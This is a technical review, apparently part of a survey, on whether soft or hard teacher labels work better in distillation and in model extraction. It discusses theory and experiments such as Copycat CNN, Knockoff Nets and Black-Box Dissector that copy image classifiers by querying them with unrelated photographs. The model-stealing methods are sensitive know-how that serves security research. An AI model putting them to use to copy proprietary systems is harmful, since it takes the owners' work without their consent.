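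Either could be right. The two confident outputs may resemble the 91% that the digit classifier gave to random noise, in which case hard labels help by limiting each image to one vote. Or those two images may contain a feature the teacher learned in training, while the other three contain none. In that case, soft labels rightly give the two confident outputs more weight, whereas hard labels let three near-guesses outvote them.

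When several people label each example, a model can be trained on every person's label or on the majority vote. Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022) compared the two in *How many labelers do you have?* As the number of labelers grows, the share of votes for each class approaches a soft label, while the majority vote approaches a hard one.

The theory covers two classes and a linear student, with $m$ people labeling each example. If the student's model of how people label is correct, the variance in the direction of its learned boundary falls as $1/m$ when it trains on all the labels, but only as $1/\sqrt m$ when it trains on majority votes. With 100 people per example, the reductions are hundredfold and tenfold. If the model is wrong, adding people no longer brings the $1/m$ improvement for the student trained on all the labels, but the variance still falls as $1/\sqrt m$ for the student trained on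 majority votes.

This supports the idea that rounding protects a student whose assumptions are wrong. However, the theory assumes that everyone labels using the same underlying boundary, so it doesn't cover a shared bias like the overrated class 3. In Cheng and colleagues' own experiments, students trained on all labels had lower classification error than students trained on majority votes. The majority-vote students also gave unreliable probabilities, which matters if anyone intends to use them.

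### An ideal learner never loses by seeing more

It may seem impossible for the soft label to be the worse target, since anyone who has it can compute the hard label. The data-processing inequality from information theory makes the objection exact. Let $W$ be whatever the student is supposed to learn, $P$ the teacher's soft labels and $H$ the hard labels computed from them. Then

$$I(W;H) \le I(W;P)$$

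where $I$ is the mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The practical reason is simple: a learner with soft labels can always take the top classes, ignore the rest and do what the hard-label learner would have done. The best possible use of soft labels is therefore at least as good as the best possible use of hard labels.

Zhao and Zhu (2023) quantify the advantage in *Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains*. Their student is a lookup table with an entry for each combination of $|S|$ possible inputs and $|A|$ classes, and it receives $n$ labelled queries. Its error is half the sum of the absolute differences between its probabilities and the teacher's, averaged over the inputs. The table below gives the best worst-case error rates any student can achieve, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. The last column is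 for 100 inputs, 10 classes and 100,000 queries.

| What the student sees for each query | Error rate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One class, drawn at random from the teacher's probabilities | $\sqrt{\lvert S\rvert\lvert A\rvert/n}$ | 0.1 |
| The drawn class and its probability | $\lvert S\rvert\lvert A\rvert/n$ | 0.01 |
| All the probabilities | $\lvert S\rvert/n$ | 0.001 |

The first row uses labels drawn at random from the teacher's probabilities. Zhao and Zhu call these hard labels, but elsewhere the term means the teacher's top class. Random draws reveal the teacher's probabilities if the same input is labeled often enough, while the top class alone never reveals them. Much of the gain in the table therefore comes from the familiar advantage of probabilities over random draws.

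The theorem allows queries from any distribution, including one unrelated to the teacher's training data, but it draws the test inputs from that same distribution and counts the teacher's output as the correct answer. A student that perfectly copied how a digit classifier sorts images of dogs would therefore have zero error. The theorem concerns how well a student matches the teacher on the proxy data, and implies little about the student's accuracy on digits.

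The middle row also shows how extra information can do harm. One obvious way to use the drawn class's probability is to multiply each example's cross-entropy by it. Zhao and Zhu prove that, for a single input, a student trained this way converges to the squares of the teacher's probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1. If the teacher gives (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the student ends up near (0.91, 0.07, 0.02), no matter how much data it gets. A student that sees only the drawn classes and uses ordinary cross-entropy converges to the teacher's probabilities.

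The student with more information performs worse because its loss uses that information poorly. A loss based on squared differences between log-probabilities fixes this and achieves the faster rate.

Soft-label distillation on data from another domain can fail because the loss trains the student to match every probability, including the noise, without weighting each one by how reliable it is. If the student were a lookup table, a strange entry for a dog wouldn't change the entry for a digit. But a neural network uses the same weights for both, so a small one has to fit some inputs less accurately in order to fit others.

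In the five-image example, a student can match the teacher's probabilities on both groups if it can tell the two images on which the teacher is confident from the other three. Otherwise, it must give the same answer for all five, and the soft loss sets that answer by averaging the teacher's probabilities, whether or not the confident ones are meaningful. Zhao and Zhu leave students of limited capacity to future work.

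When the student trains on the teacher's own data, its limited capacity is an argument for soft labels. But the supporting theorem, by Mandal and colleagues, assumes that the teacher is right on every training input, so that matching its outputs also means learning the task. On inputs from another domain, such as photographs of dogs, the teacher can be wrong, and the student can match its outputs without learning the task.

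An ideal learner would avoid the problem by identifying the noise in each soft label, but that requires knowledge of how the teacher errs on unfamiliar inputs, which an outsider usually lacks. Training on hard labels amounts to a crude guess that only the top class is reliable.

### Noise for accuracy, signal for fidelity

The definition of $t$ depends on the student's purpose. If the teacher gives an image of a dog a 0.87 probability of being a 3, a student that will only read digits gains little from copying the number, but a student that should respond as the teacher does to every input needs exactly that number. For the latter student, the most useful target is $p$, so the soft label has no error. In the third row of the three-class example, the soft label's error falls from 0.26 to 0, and the hard label's is 0.42.

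The distinction matters less when the goal is for the student to match the teacher on ordinary digits. In that case, the teacher's outputs on images of dogs help only if they contain information about the boundaries between digits.

Lee and Cheon (2020), in *Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks*, showed that soft labels can transfer a teacher's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs even when the student never sees any. They first used images from TinyImageNet to train a teacher to give flat probabilities to images outside its classes. They then trained students only on in-domain images, using a mixture of true labels and the teacher's soft labels.

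One experiment measured how reliably each model's outputs separate familiar from unfamiliar images. A score of 50 is no better than guessing, and 100 is perfect. When the unfamiliar images were house numbers, the teacher scored 94.2, a student with the same architecture scored 94.5, and a student with a different architecture and half as many weights scored 94.2. The scores were further apart when the unfamiliar images were MNIST digits, with the teacher at 84.3 and the students at 91.0 and 93.3.

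When Lee and Cheon spread a little probability evenly over the wrong classes, the models became worse at recognising unfamiliar images. The useful information was therefore in how the teacher divided the probability, not in softness alone. However, their measure compares how well two models separate groups of images, so two models with the same score can still disagree about individual images.

Variation that looks like pure noise can even improve accuracy if the student resembles the teacher closely enough. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studies networks whose shared layers feed two sets of outputs, the ten digit scores and auxiliary outputs that are never trained on labels. The teacher learns MNIST through the digit scores. The student then trains only on images of random noise, learning to match the teacher's auxiliary outputs. It ends up classifying real digits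 much better than chance, but only if it started from the same random weights as the teacher.

Learning the digits moves the teacher's shared layers, which also changes its auxiliary outputs on noise. A student with the same starting weights can reproduce those changes by moving its own layers in a related direction. In an idealised version with one training step each, the student's digit scores change by approximately

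$$\Delta z \approx \eta\,\eta_T\, M M^{\top}(-\nabla \ell)$$

where $-\nabla\ell$ is the direction that reduces the teacher's loss on the digit, $\eta$ and $\eta_T$ are the step sizes of student and teacher, and $M$ depends on the shared layers and both sets of output weights. A matrix of the form $MM^\top$ never reverses the direction it acts on, so the student's scores can't move against the direction that helped the teacher. With different starting weights the two factors no longer match, and the guarantee disappears.

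These outputs aren't class probabilities, and an outsider rarely knows the teacher's starting weights. Still, the experiment shows that outputs on meaningless images can contain a lot of information about the teacher's task. Whether that information is signal or noise depends on both the student and the teacher.

### Hard labels that remove noise

In some theoretical work, hard labels remove a different kind of noise, the wrong labels in the teacher's own training set. Random mistakes in those labels partly cancel when a model averages over many examples, so retraining the model on its own top predicted classes can help.

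*Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy* proves its result for a linear classifier and two classes that a straight boundary can separate with a margin. Each label has the same probability of being wrong, regardless of the input, and that probability must be close to one half. The number of examples must also fall within a range, which is roughly 92,000 to a million for 100 input features and 45% wrong labels, leaving out constants and the effect of the margin. The gain grows with the separation between the classes and with the share of wrong labels. The theorem compares the retrained model with the original one and doesn't cover soft labels.

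The accompanying experiments added wrong labels on purpose to protect the privacy of the real ones. In the noisiest CIFAR-10 test, 32.6% of the given labels were correct, compared with 59.3% of the model's predictions for the same images. Retraining on all the predictions raised test accuracy from 57.8% to 60.1%. Retraining only on images whose predicted and given labels agreed raised it to 63.8%, even though it used only about 31% of the images. Someone querying a digit classifier with images of dogs can't use this filter, because those images have no digit labels to compare with the predictions.

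Takanami and colleagues, who credited hard labels with most of the improvement from retraining, compared them with soft labels. Their data form two overlapping Gaussian clouds, one per class, and the teacher and student train on the same inputs. They set every adjustable quantity to its best value, including the temperature of the soft labels. Hard labels are the limit of soft labels as the temperature goes to zero, so the best soft labels can't do worse than hard ones in this analysis. This is the same reasoning as the data-processing argument, with optimal tuning in place of the ideal learner.

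The extra information in soft labels helped only a little. Soft labels had a clear relative advantage when few training labels were wrong or data were scarce, but the absolute gains in those cases were modest. When no labels were wrong, any improvement had to come from the probabilities, and a linear version of the model improved by less than 0.4%.

The calculation uses the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that does not give a rigorous proof, though simulations agreed with it. Takanami and colleagues also tested the idea on CIFAR-10 images of cats and dogs with 40% of the labels wrong, retraining only the last layer of a network already trained on ImageNet. At moderate sample sizes, distillation improved the result by about 5%, and hard labels gave a substantial part of that benefit.

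*Self-Boost via Optimal Retraining* (2025) derives the best way to combine a model's predictions with the original noisy labels for two idealised kinds of data. This is possible because the paper's mathematical model specifies how errors enter the labels.

These results apply only partly when the domain changes. In both settings, rounding helps when the teacher's top class is more reliable than its exact probabilities. But a teacher's errors on unfamiliar images may share a bias, so averaging may not cancel them as it cancels independent mistakes in training labels. The theories also assume that every input has a true class and that the test data resemble the training data. Neither assumption holds for a student that learns to classify digits from images of dogs.

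### When the domain shifts gradually

*Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Kumar, Ma and Liang, 2020) provides the closest theory that involves a change of domain. A classifier learns from labelled data in one domain and then adapts to a series of unlabelled domains, each slightly further from the first. At each step, the current model labels the new inputs and a new model trains on those labels.

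For linear classifiers with a margin, hard labels provably limit how much the loss can grow if each shift is smaller than the margin. But if each shift is half the margin, the bound allows the loss to quadruple with every shift, before adding the error from finite data.

They tested this on MNIST digits rotated gradually from 0 to 60 degrees, and on two other datasets:

| Dataset | Soft labels | Hard labels |
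|---|---|---|
| Rotating digits | 44.1% | 83.8% |
| Artificial Gaussian data | 90.5% | 99.3% |
| School portraits, 1905 to 1973 | 80.1% | 82.6% |

Hard labels clearly work better in this procedure, but mainly for a reason that doesn't apply to model extraction. The student here is an updated version of the teacher. If it trains on its own soft labels, its current weights already minimise the loss, so training doesn't change it. Training on hard labels makes it more confident, which moves its boundary. A student in model extraction starts with different weights, so it can learn a lot from the teacher's soft labels.

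At each step, the hard-label procedure also used the probabilities to drop the 10% of images on which the model was least confident, although the findings were similar without this filter. A trainer can likewise use the full output to choose which inputs to keep and then train on the top class alone.

The size of the shift mattered more than the form of the label. In another run, a digit classifier that never adapted got 31.9% of the most rotated digits right. Training it directly on its own hard labels for those digits raised this only to 33.0%, while training it through the intermediate angles raised it to 87.9%. *Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2023) argues that large jumps are likely to fail because the model's labels for the next domain can become much less accurate. The most probable class is then wrong too often for rounding to help.

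Kumar and colleagues measured success on the new domain, where they aimed to improve on the original classifier. In model extraction, the student trains on the new domain but must perform well on the old one, so even perfect adaptation to the new domain wouldn't guarantee an accurate copy of the teacher.

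## Copying image classifiers with unrelated photographs

*Copycat CNN* (Correia-Silva, Berriel and colleagues, 2018) copied image classifiers by training students on hard labels alone, using photographs that were mostly unrelated to the classifiers' tasks. *Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) did much the same with soft labels. Both produced accurate students, but comparing their results doesn't show which kind of label is better, because *Copycat CNN* used about fifty times as many photographs and mostly different teachers.

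Later experiments compared students trained on soft labels with students trained on hard labels for the same photographs. The soft-label students did better, by anywhere from less than one percentage point to almost 37, but much of that variation probably has little to do with the labels.

### Three million photographs, one class each

The 2018 experiment used about 3.4 million pictures from ImageNet and from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. The teachers recognised facial expressions, common objects, and pedestrian crossings in satellite images. Every student reached at least 93.7% of its teacher's performance.

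A second *Copycat CNN* paper by Correia-Silva, Berriel and colleagues (2021) extended the test to seven tasks, with 3,088,392 photographs from the same two sources. Teacher and student were both VGG-16, a large convolutional network. The last two columns of this table give the student's accuracy as a percentage of the teacher's:

| Task | Classes | Teacher's accuracy | Student, foreign photographs | Student, problem-domain pictures |
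|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human actions | 101 | 69.2% | 96.7% | 58.3% |
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 94.5% |
| Facial expressions | 7 | 88.7% | 98.1% | 93.8% |
| Common objects | 9 | 95.2% | 98.4% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians | 2 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.6% |
| House numbers | 10 | 92.4% | 99.0% | 98.7% |
| Traffic signs | 30 | 97.9% | 100.0% | 84.2% |
| Average | | | 98.8% | 88.9% |

All the students in the table trained on the teacher's hard labels. The unrelated photographs probably worked better because there were so many more of them. The problem-domain sets held between 19,600 and 269,100 pictures, and Oliynyk and colleagues point to this difference in size.

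The percentages compare accuracies, so they are weak evidence of fidelity. Correia-Silva and colleagues also compared heat maps showing which pixels influenced individual predictions, and the teacher's and student's maps looked similar on most tasks.

A teacher may assign most photographs from another domain to a few classes. A student could then lower its training loss by rarely predicting the other classes, even though the test set contains many examples of them. Correia-Silva and colleagues therefore balanced the photographs after the teacher had labelled them. They duplicated random photographs in classes with too few and dropped random ones from classes with too many, until every class had the same number.

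Balancing can't help with a class that the teacher never ranks first. When the researchers replaced the photographs with 3 million images of random pixels, some classes received no images, and the researchers concluded that copying with random pixels doesn't work.

Soft labels might have helped some of those students, because they include a probability for every class, even one the teacher never ranks first. In the tests by Truong and colleagues, students trained on soft labels for random noise learned to classify house numbers but not CIFAR-10 images. Correia-Silva and colleagues didn't try soft labels from their own teachers.

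To see why photographs work, Correia-Silva and colleagues examined the teacher's last hidden layer, which turns each picture into 4,096 numbers. For digits and facial expressions, they took 100 of the teacher's training pictures per class and added, for each picture, three nearby unrelated photographs that the teacher had put in the same class. They plotted everything in two dimensions with t-SNE, which tries to keep neighbouring points together.

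The training pictures formed a cluster for each class, and the unrelated photographs were scattered more loosely around these clusters. Correia-Silva and colleagues took this as support for their idea that unrelated photographs cover the region where the teacher separates its classes. If so, enough hard labels would show where the boundaries between classes lie, without any probabilities.

The plot is weak evidence because the researchers chose the foreign photographs for being close to the training pictures. They also standardised the two groups separately, which removes any overall offset between them. The plot shows that some of the 200,000 photographs they searched landed near each class, but not whether a typical photograph would.

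Hard labels also worked for a smaller student. AlexNet, an older and weaker network, reached about 54% accuracy on human actions, or 78.0% of the teacher's accuracy. The same network reached only 58.0% accuracy when trained on the teacher's own data with true labels, so most of the gap with the teacher came from the network's size.

These experiments show that hard labels can be enough when photographs are plentiful. None of them included a student trained on probabilities, so they don't show whether soft labels would have done better. Correia-Silva and colleagues used hard labels because some companies return nothing else. They don't claim that students learn more from hard labels, and they cite Hinton and colleagues for the view that soft labels make a model's knowledge easier to extract.

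The same limit applies to a 2019 method by Mosafi, David and Netanyahu, which merges unrelated pictures into composite images. According to Correia-Silva and colleagues, it used only hard labels, as the first Copycat paper had.

### Sixty thousand photographs with full probabilities

Orekondy and colleagues copied four teachers. The teachers and students were all ResNet-34 networks that started from weights trained on ImageNet. Each student trained on 60,000 random photographs from either ImageNet or OpenImages, a collection from the photo site Flickr, using the teacher's soft labels at a temperature of 1. For reference, other students trained on the teacher's own training images, also with its soft labels.

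| Teacher's task | Classes also in ImageNet | Teacher | Student, teacher's images | Student, ImageNet | Student, OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of object | 42% | 78.8% | 82.6% | 75.4% | 73.6% |
| 200 bird species | 1% | 76.5% | 70.3% | 68.0% | 65.6% |
| 67 indoor scenes | 15% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 66.5% | 69.9% |
| 5 grades of diabetic eye disease | 0% | 58.1% | 54.3% | 47.7% | 47.0% |

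The students trained on unrelated photographs reached between 81% and 96% of their teachers' accuracy. For bird classification, training the student on 60,000 unrelated photographs worked almost as well as training it on the teacher's own 6,000 training images.

The four teachers differed in how closely the photographs resembled their training data. ImageNet includes 42% of the object classes. It includes few of the 200 bird species but many other birds, and when Orekondy and colleagues used an algorithm to choose which ImageNet categories to send to the bird teacher, the categories it chose most often included goldfinches, house finches and juncos. Only the eye-disease teacher, which grades photographs of retinas, received no images like those it was trained on.

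That algorithm used the teacher's probabilities to choose photographs as well as to label them. It favoured photographs for which the teacher gave its top class a much higher probability than the runner-up, predicted a neglected class, or still disagreed with the student. It raised the bird student's accuracy from 65.6% to 70.1% with OpenImages but lowered the eye-disease student's accuracy from 47.7% to 44.6% with ImageNet. The eye-disease teacher was confident about every image, so its confidence did little to help the algorithm choose among them.

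In another test, which used the teacher for 256 kinds of object, Orekondy and colleagues cut down the soft labels before training. The table compares each student with one trained on the full probabilities:

| What the student saw | Share of the full soft-label student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Top class only | 76% to 84%, depending on the number of photographs |
| Two highest probabilities | 91% |
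| Five highest probabilities | 96% |
| All probabilities, rounded to two decimals | 99% |

This experiment directly compares hard and soft labels on photographs mostly from another domain, and soft labels perform clearly better. Adding just the second-highest probability recovers about half of the performance lost with hard labels, and adding the next three recovers much of the rest.

Deleting the 251 lowest probabilities reduced the student's accuracy by about 4%, which suggests that they were not mostly harmful label noise. Rounding, which sets every probability below 0.005 to zero, neither helped nor did much harm.

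There are two reasons for caution. First, Orekondy and colleagues did not rescale the probabilities they kept, so photographs the teacher was unsure about also counted for less in training. Second, this teacher shares more classes with ImageNet than the other three, so its probabilities were probably the least noisy.

### The same photographs with both labels

*Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (Atli, Szyller and colleagues, 2019) repeated the Knockoff Nets procedure with five teachers and 100,000 ImageNet photographs. It compared students that received all the probabilities with students that received only the top class. Teachers and students were again ResNet-34 networks with ImageNet weights.

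| Teacher's task | Classes | Teacher | Hard labels | Soft labels | Soft labels, separate test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 256 | 74.6% | 41.9% | 68.5% | 72.2% |
| Bird species | 200 | 77.2% | 18.0% | 54.8% | 70.9% |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 98.1% | 91.6% | 92.4% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 94.6% | 53.6% | 71.1% | 88.2% |
| Diabetic eye disease | 5 | 71.1% | 54.7% | 59.3% | 53.5% |

Soft labels gave higher accuracy than hard labels on all five tasks, by 36.8 points for birds and 0.8 for traffic signs. Atli and colleagues describe the loss from hard labels as low or zero for the three teachers with the fewest classes, but they report a loss of 17.5 points for CIFAR-10, one of the three.

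The last column comes from another test in the same paper, which apparently used the same set-up for soft labels. The two sets of soft-label results differ by as much as 17.1 points, and Atli and colleagues don't explain why. For objects, birds and CIFAR-10, the soft-label students do much better than the hard-label student in both sets. For eye disease, the hard-label student does worse than one soft-label student and better than the other, so there is no clear advantage for either kind of label.

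Wang and colleagues (2021) also compared soft and hard labels on ImageNet photographs in *Black-Box Dissector*. They tested Knockoff Nets and several versions of ActiveThief, a method by Pal and colleagues that picks informative photographs from a large pool. One version picks the photographs on which the student is least certain, and another picks those least like the photographs already used.

With a CIFAR-10 teacher, these methods were much less accurate with hard labels than with soft ones. Wang and colleagues reported a maximum accuracy drop of 30.50%. Accuracy also fell as they gave the student fewer of the highest probabilities, which agrees with the truncation test in *Knockoff Nets*.

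Oliynyk and colleagues also found that probabilities always gave better results than labels in such comparisons, based on six of the 44 earlier papers in their table. Four of the six used images from outside the teacher's problem domain, one used original data and one used artificial images. Their own experiments didn't compare the two, because the teachers returned only labels.

### Why the gaps differ so much

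Some of the disagreement probably comes from how well each study trained its hard-label students. Wang and colleagues and Atli and colleagues both applied the Knockoff Nets method with hard labels to three of the same tasks:

| Teacher's task | Atli and colleagues, 100,000 photographs | Wang and colleagues, 30,000 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 53.6% | 74.4% |
| Objects | 41.9% | 55.3% |
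| Bird species | 18.0% | 28.0% |

Wang and colleagues trained much better students than Atli and colleagues did, with less than a third as many photographs, although the teachers' accuracies were within four percentage points of each other. Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 student also beat the 71.1% that Atli and colleagues got from soft labels in the direct comparison. The studies differed in training time, learning rate and image processing, among other things. The Knockoff Nets training recipe was also designed for soft labels, and settings that suit soft labels may let a student overfit hard ones.

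Another result from Wang and colleagues suggests that hard-label students could have been more accurate. In one version of their own hard-label method, they doubled the weight decay, a penalty on large weights that limits overfitting. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 79.0% to 80.1%.

Orekondy and colleagues trained their soft-label students on unrelated photographs at a temperature of 1, and these students might also have done better at a different temperature. A fair comparison would tune the settings separately for soft and hard labels, which none of these studies reports doing.

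The number of classes also matters. Atli and colleagues saw the largest losses with the two teachers that have 200 or more classes, and they reason that a single class is less informative when there are many. Having more classes also leaves fewer photographs for each. If the teacher's top predictions for 100,000 photographs were spread evenly, each of 200 bird species would get 500 photographs, while each CIFAR-10 class would get 10,000.

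In practice, the photographs aren't spread evenly across the teacher's classes. When Atli and colleagues sent theirs to the CIFAR-10 teacher, it classified few of them as deer or horses. The student trained on those soft labels was 17 points less accurate than its teacher on horses and 11 points less on deer, but only 2 points less on automobiles. Soft labels therefore don't remove the imbalance problem. Atli and colleagues suggest that an outsider might rebalance the set, as Correia-Silva and colleagues did, but they don't report testing this.

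Better coverage of the classes can make up for some of the information that hard labels lack. In Wang and colleagues' tests with 30,000 photographs, choosing photographs unlike those already used raised the hard-label accuracy of their own method on birds from 36.3% to 44.4%, but lowered it slightly on CIFAR-10. Soft labels may therefore help on tasks with many classes partly because they give the student some information about classes the teacher rarely ranks first.

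Pretrained weights can matter more than the form of the label. Oliynyk and colleagues trained two students on the same teacher's hard labels for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. A small network with random initial weights reached 50.3% accuracy, and a ResNet-18 initialized with ImageNet weights reached 82.2%. The architectures also differed, but the gap is nearly as large as the biggest difference between soft and hard labels in Atli and colleagues' table.

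Pretraining also affects how noisy the teacher's probabilities are. The teachers in *Knockoff Nets* started from weights trained on ImageNet, so their earlier layers had already been trained on ImageNet photographs, even though these were unrelated to the teachers' tasks. Their probabilities for these photographs were probably less arbitrary than a digit classifier's for a picture of a dog. The teacher need not be pretrained on the same photographs that are used to copy it, since OpenImages worked about as well.

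Atli and colleagues also copied two teachers trained from random weights. With soft labels, the student of a nine-layer CIFAR-10 network kept 73% of its teacher's accuracy, compared with 93% for the student of the pretrained teacher. The student of a five-layer traffic-sign network kept about 60%, compared with 97%. These teachers were also smaller and were trained differently, so pretraining may not explain the whole difference. Atli and colleagues report no hard-label students for these two teachers, although a comparison of labels would have been useful because the teachers' outputs on photographs are likely to be noisier.

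The number of photographs could also affect the comparison. In *Knockoff Nets*, hard-label students reached 76% to 84% of the soft-label students' accuracy at every number of photographs tried, up to tens of thousands. The Copycat students had millions of photographs, but on most tasks their accuracy levelled off at about 100,000. On the 101 human actions, it seemed to level off only after a million.

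When Correia-Silva and colleagues copied a commercial service that recognises emotions in faces, the student reached 90.3% of the service's performance with a million photographs and 96.2% with 1.5 million. Using 3 million added only 0.2 points.

With 3 million photographs, the hard-label students averaged 98.8% of their teachers' accuracy. Soft labels could have added little unless the students became more accurate than their teachers, which did happen with the 256 kinds of object when Orekondy and colleagues used the teacher's own images. The choice of label therefore matters most when there are few photographs or many classes.

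Small gaps between soft and hard labels may also be due to chance. Correia-Silva and colleagues trained three facial-expression teachers that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training images, then copied each one. The students' accuracy, as a percentage of their teachers', had a standard deviation of 1.3 points, more than the 0.8-point gap on traffic signs.

### Which label suffers from the noise?

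If soft labels contain more noise on less familiar inputs, their advantage should shrink as the photographs become less like the teacher's own kind of image. Atli and colleagues' results provide a rough test, because they also built a filter to separate ImageNet photographs from the teacher's kind of image, which should be easier when the two differ more.

| Teacher's task | Foreign photographs the filter caught | Advantage of soft labels |
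|---|---|---|
| Objects | 63% | 26.6 points |
| Bird species | 93% | 36.8 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 96% | 17.5 points |
| Diabetic eye disease | 99% | 4.6 points |
| Traffic signs | 99% | 0.8 points |

The advantage is smallest for the two tasks least like ImageNet. The number of classes can't fully explain this, because the traffic-sign task has more classes than CIFAR-10 but a much smaller advantage.

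But there are other explanations. Orekondy and colleagues found that their eye-disease teacher gave high-confidence predictions for every image. If Atli and colleagues' teacher did too, its soft labels were nearly hard labels, and the two students had almost the same targets. On traffic signs, both students came within seven points of a very accurate teacher, which left little room for a difference between them. Five tasks are also too few to separate these effects. Even where the photographs were least like the teacher's training images, hard labels did not do better than soft labels in the direct comparison.

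Wang and colleagues argue that images from another domain are a noisy substitute for the teacher's data, and that a student trained on hard labels will overfit that noise. Their loss curves for a CIFAR-10 student show overfitting but don't establish whether label noise caused it, since a small set of photographs could have the same effect.

In one of their examples, they gave an ImageNet photograph to a teacher that recognises 200 bird species. The teacher was uncertain, and its top two classes were Anna's hummingbird, at 13.6%, and common yellowthroat, at 11.7%. If the soft label were the ideal target, rounding it to a hard label would give a squared error of at least 0.76, compared with 0.14 in the earlier three-class example.

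In this case, the runner-up, the yellowthroat, seems to reflect something the teacher had learned about birds rather than noise, even though a teacher that gives its top species 13.6% is not far from guessing. Wang and colleagues looked at which parts of the photograph had raised each probability. Different regions had raised the probabilities for the hummingbird and the yellowthroat, and each region looked somewhat like the bird in question.

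Their copying method tests the idea more broadly by covering the part of a photograph that seems responsible for the top class and querying the teacher again, so that another class can come first. The student still receives only hard labels, but it learns something about the classes the teacher ranks below the first. With a CIFAR-10 teacher and 30,000 queries, the full method reached 80.5% accuracy, compared with 76.1% without the covering step and 77.1% with random parts covered instead.

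Most of the improvement therefore depended on covering the right part of the picture. This suggests that the lower-ranked classes contained useful information about the teacher's task even for unrelated photographs. The covered pictures may also have helped the student learn which parts of an image the teacher relies on.

Another part of the method trains the student partly on its own averaged probabilities, and removing this part lowered accuracy from 80.5% to 79.0%. Wang and colleagues then replaced it with label smoothing, which spreads a fixed share of each hard label's probability equally over the other classes. Accuracy fell further, to 78.2% with mild smoothing and 77.5% with stronger smoothing. Softness alone therefore did not help, and the benefit depended on which classes received the extra probability, as in Menon and colleagues' experiments on familiar data.

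## Mixing the teacher's data with foreign data

A large photo collection may happen to contain pictures that suit the teacher's task. If 1% of three million photographs do, the student has 30,000 useful pictures, more than half the size of CIFAR-10's training set. The experiments with ImageNet and COCO did not control this share, so we can't tell from them how much of a student's success came from photographs that were foreign to the task.

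Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, held the number of queries fixed and varied how many came from the teacher's own domain. Access to in-domain data mattered more than the other factors they studied, including the method for choosing queries. Soft labels helped most when nearly all the queries were foreign, which is evidence against the idea that a teacher's probabilities on foreign inputs are mostly harmful noise.

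### One budget, two sources

One teacher classifies CIFAR-10 photographs. The other classifies sentence pairs from MNLI by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The foreign images came from other image collections, such as the house numbers in SVHN, or were random pixels. The foreign text came from Wikipedia or was nonsense.

When the number of queries is fixed, each added in-domain image replaces a foreign one. With 50,000 queries, for example, raising the in-domain share from 1% to 10% increases the in-domain images from 500 to 5,000 and reduces the foreign images only from 49,500 to 45,000. A large change in accuracy between those two mixtures must therefore come mainly from the extra in-domain images.

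The design addresses how much a copier saves. Papers on model extraction often assume that the copier pays for neither data nor labels. If the student needs data from the teacher's domain, the copier still has to collect them and saves only on labelling.

### Three labels for familiar data

Shafran and colleagues compared students trained on the teacher's soft labels, on its hard labels and on the true labels. When all the queries were in-domain, the three kinds of student reached nearly the same accuracy and learned at nearly the same speed.

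This isn't surprising when the teacher is accurate. A CIFAR-10 teacher's hard labels might match the true labels for 95% of images, and its soft labels are close to its hard labels wherever it is confident. Xie and colleagues' theory predicts the same for speed when labels are nearly certain.

The result is consistent with the speech experiment, in which the student had only 3% of the teacher's examples, because a student with plenty of in-domain data has less to gain from soft labels.

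### When 99% of the queries are foreign

The labels were no longer interchangeable when in-domain data became scarce. These are the students' accuracies on CIFAR-10:

| Foreign images | In-domain share | Hard labels | Soft labels | Gain from soft labels | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 1% | 26.43% | 47.24% | 20.81 points | 28% |
| SVHN | 1% | 68.14% | 75.33% | 7.19 points | 23% |
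| Random pixels | 10% | 81.31% | 82.56% | 1.25 points | 7% |

Shafran and colleagues describe the gain from soft labels as weaker for MNLI. This may be partly because MNLI has only three classes. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, a soft label for three classes contains two independent numbers, compared with nine for CIFAR-10. In an earlier version of the paper, they put the benefit of soft labels at about 4 percentage points when in-domain data are scarce, which is a better guide to the usual size of the effect than the 20.81 points for random pixels.

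Whether the labels were soft or hard affected accuracy less than the data did. With hard labels and 1% in-domain images, replacing the images of random pixels with images of house numbers raised accuracy by 41.7 points. Keeping the random pixels and increasing the in-domain share to 10% raised it by 54.9 points.

Soft labels have their largest advantage in the first row of the table, where random pixels made up 99% of the queries. The advantage almost disappears as the foreign share falls. If label noise were the main influence, soft labels should instead do worst in the first row, because random pixels are so unlike photographs, and improve relative to hard labels as the foreign share falls.

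### Where the gain could come from

The comparison changes the labels on the in-domain and the foreign images together, so the gain could come from either group.

The simplest possibility is that the gain comes from the in-domain images. With 50 photographs per class, a student can easily memorise the labels without learning much about the classes. Probabilities that show which cats look slightly like dogs may then help, as they did with the small speech sample. This would explain why the gain fades when the student has ten times as many in-domain images, but we could then learn nothing from the gain about probabilities on foreign images.

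The student may also learn something from the foreign images. In the experiments by Truong and colleagues, a student trained only on SVHN images with soft labels reached 66.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the soft labels on these images of house numbers plausibly contributed to the 7.19-point gain. Random pixels are unlikely to help in this way, because a student trained only on random noise with soft labels did no better than chance in the same experiments.

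Hard labels on random pixels might harm the student in a way that soft labels don't. Suppose the teacher gives frog a probability of 0.4 on almost every such image and splits the rest equally among the other nine classes. A student can match those soft labels by making its frog score 1.8 higher than the others. With hard labels, the target for frog is 1, so training keeps pushing the frog score up. The quickest way to raise it is to increase the constant that the student adds to its frog score for every image, which would also make it mistake real cats and trucks for frogs. In Hinton and colleagues' experiment with the missing 3, one badly set constant caused most of the errors.

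In this example, the hard label is noisier than the soft label. It turns the teacher's low-confidence prediction on a meaningless image into complete certainty, and 99% of the student's training data is labeled this way.

Training two more students would help separate these explanations. One would get soft labels only on the in-domain images, and the other only on the foreign images. If the first did as well as the student given soft labels on all images, the teacher's probabilities on the foreign images would not explain the gain.

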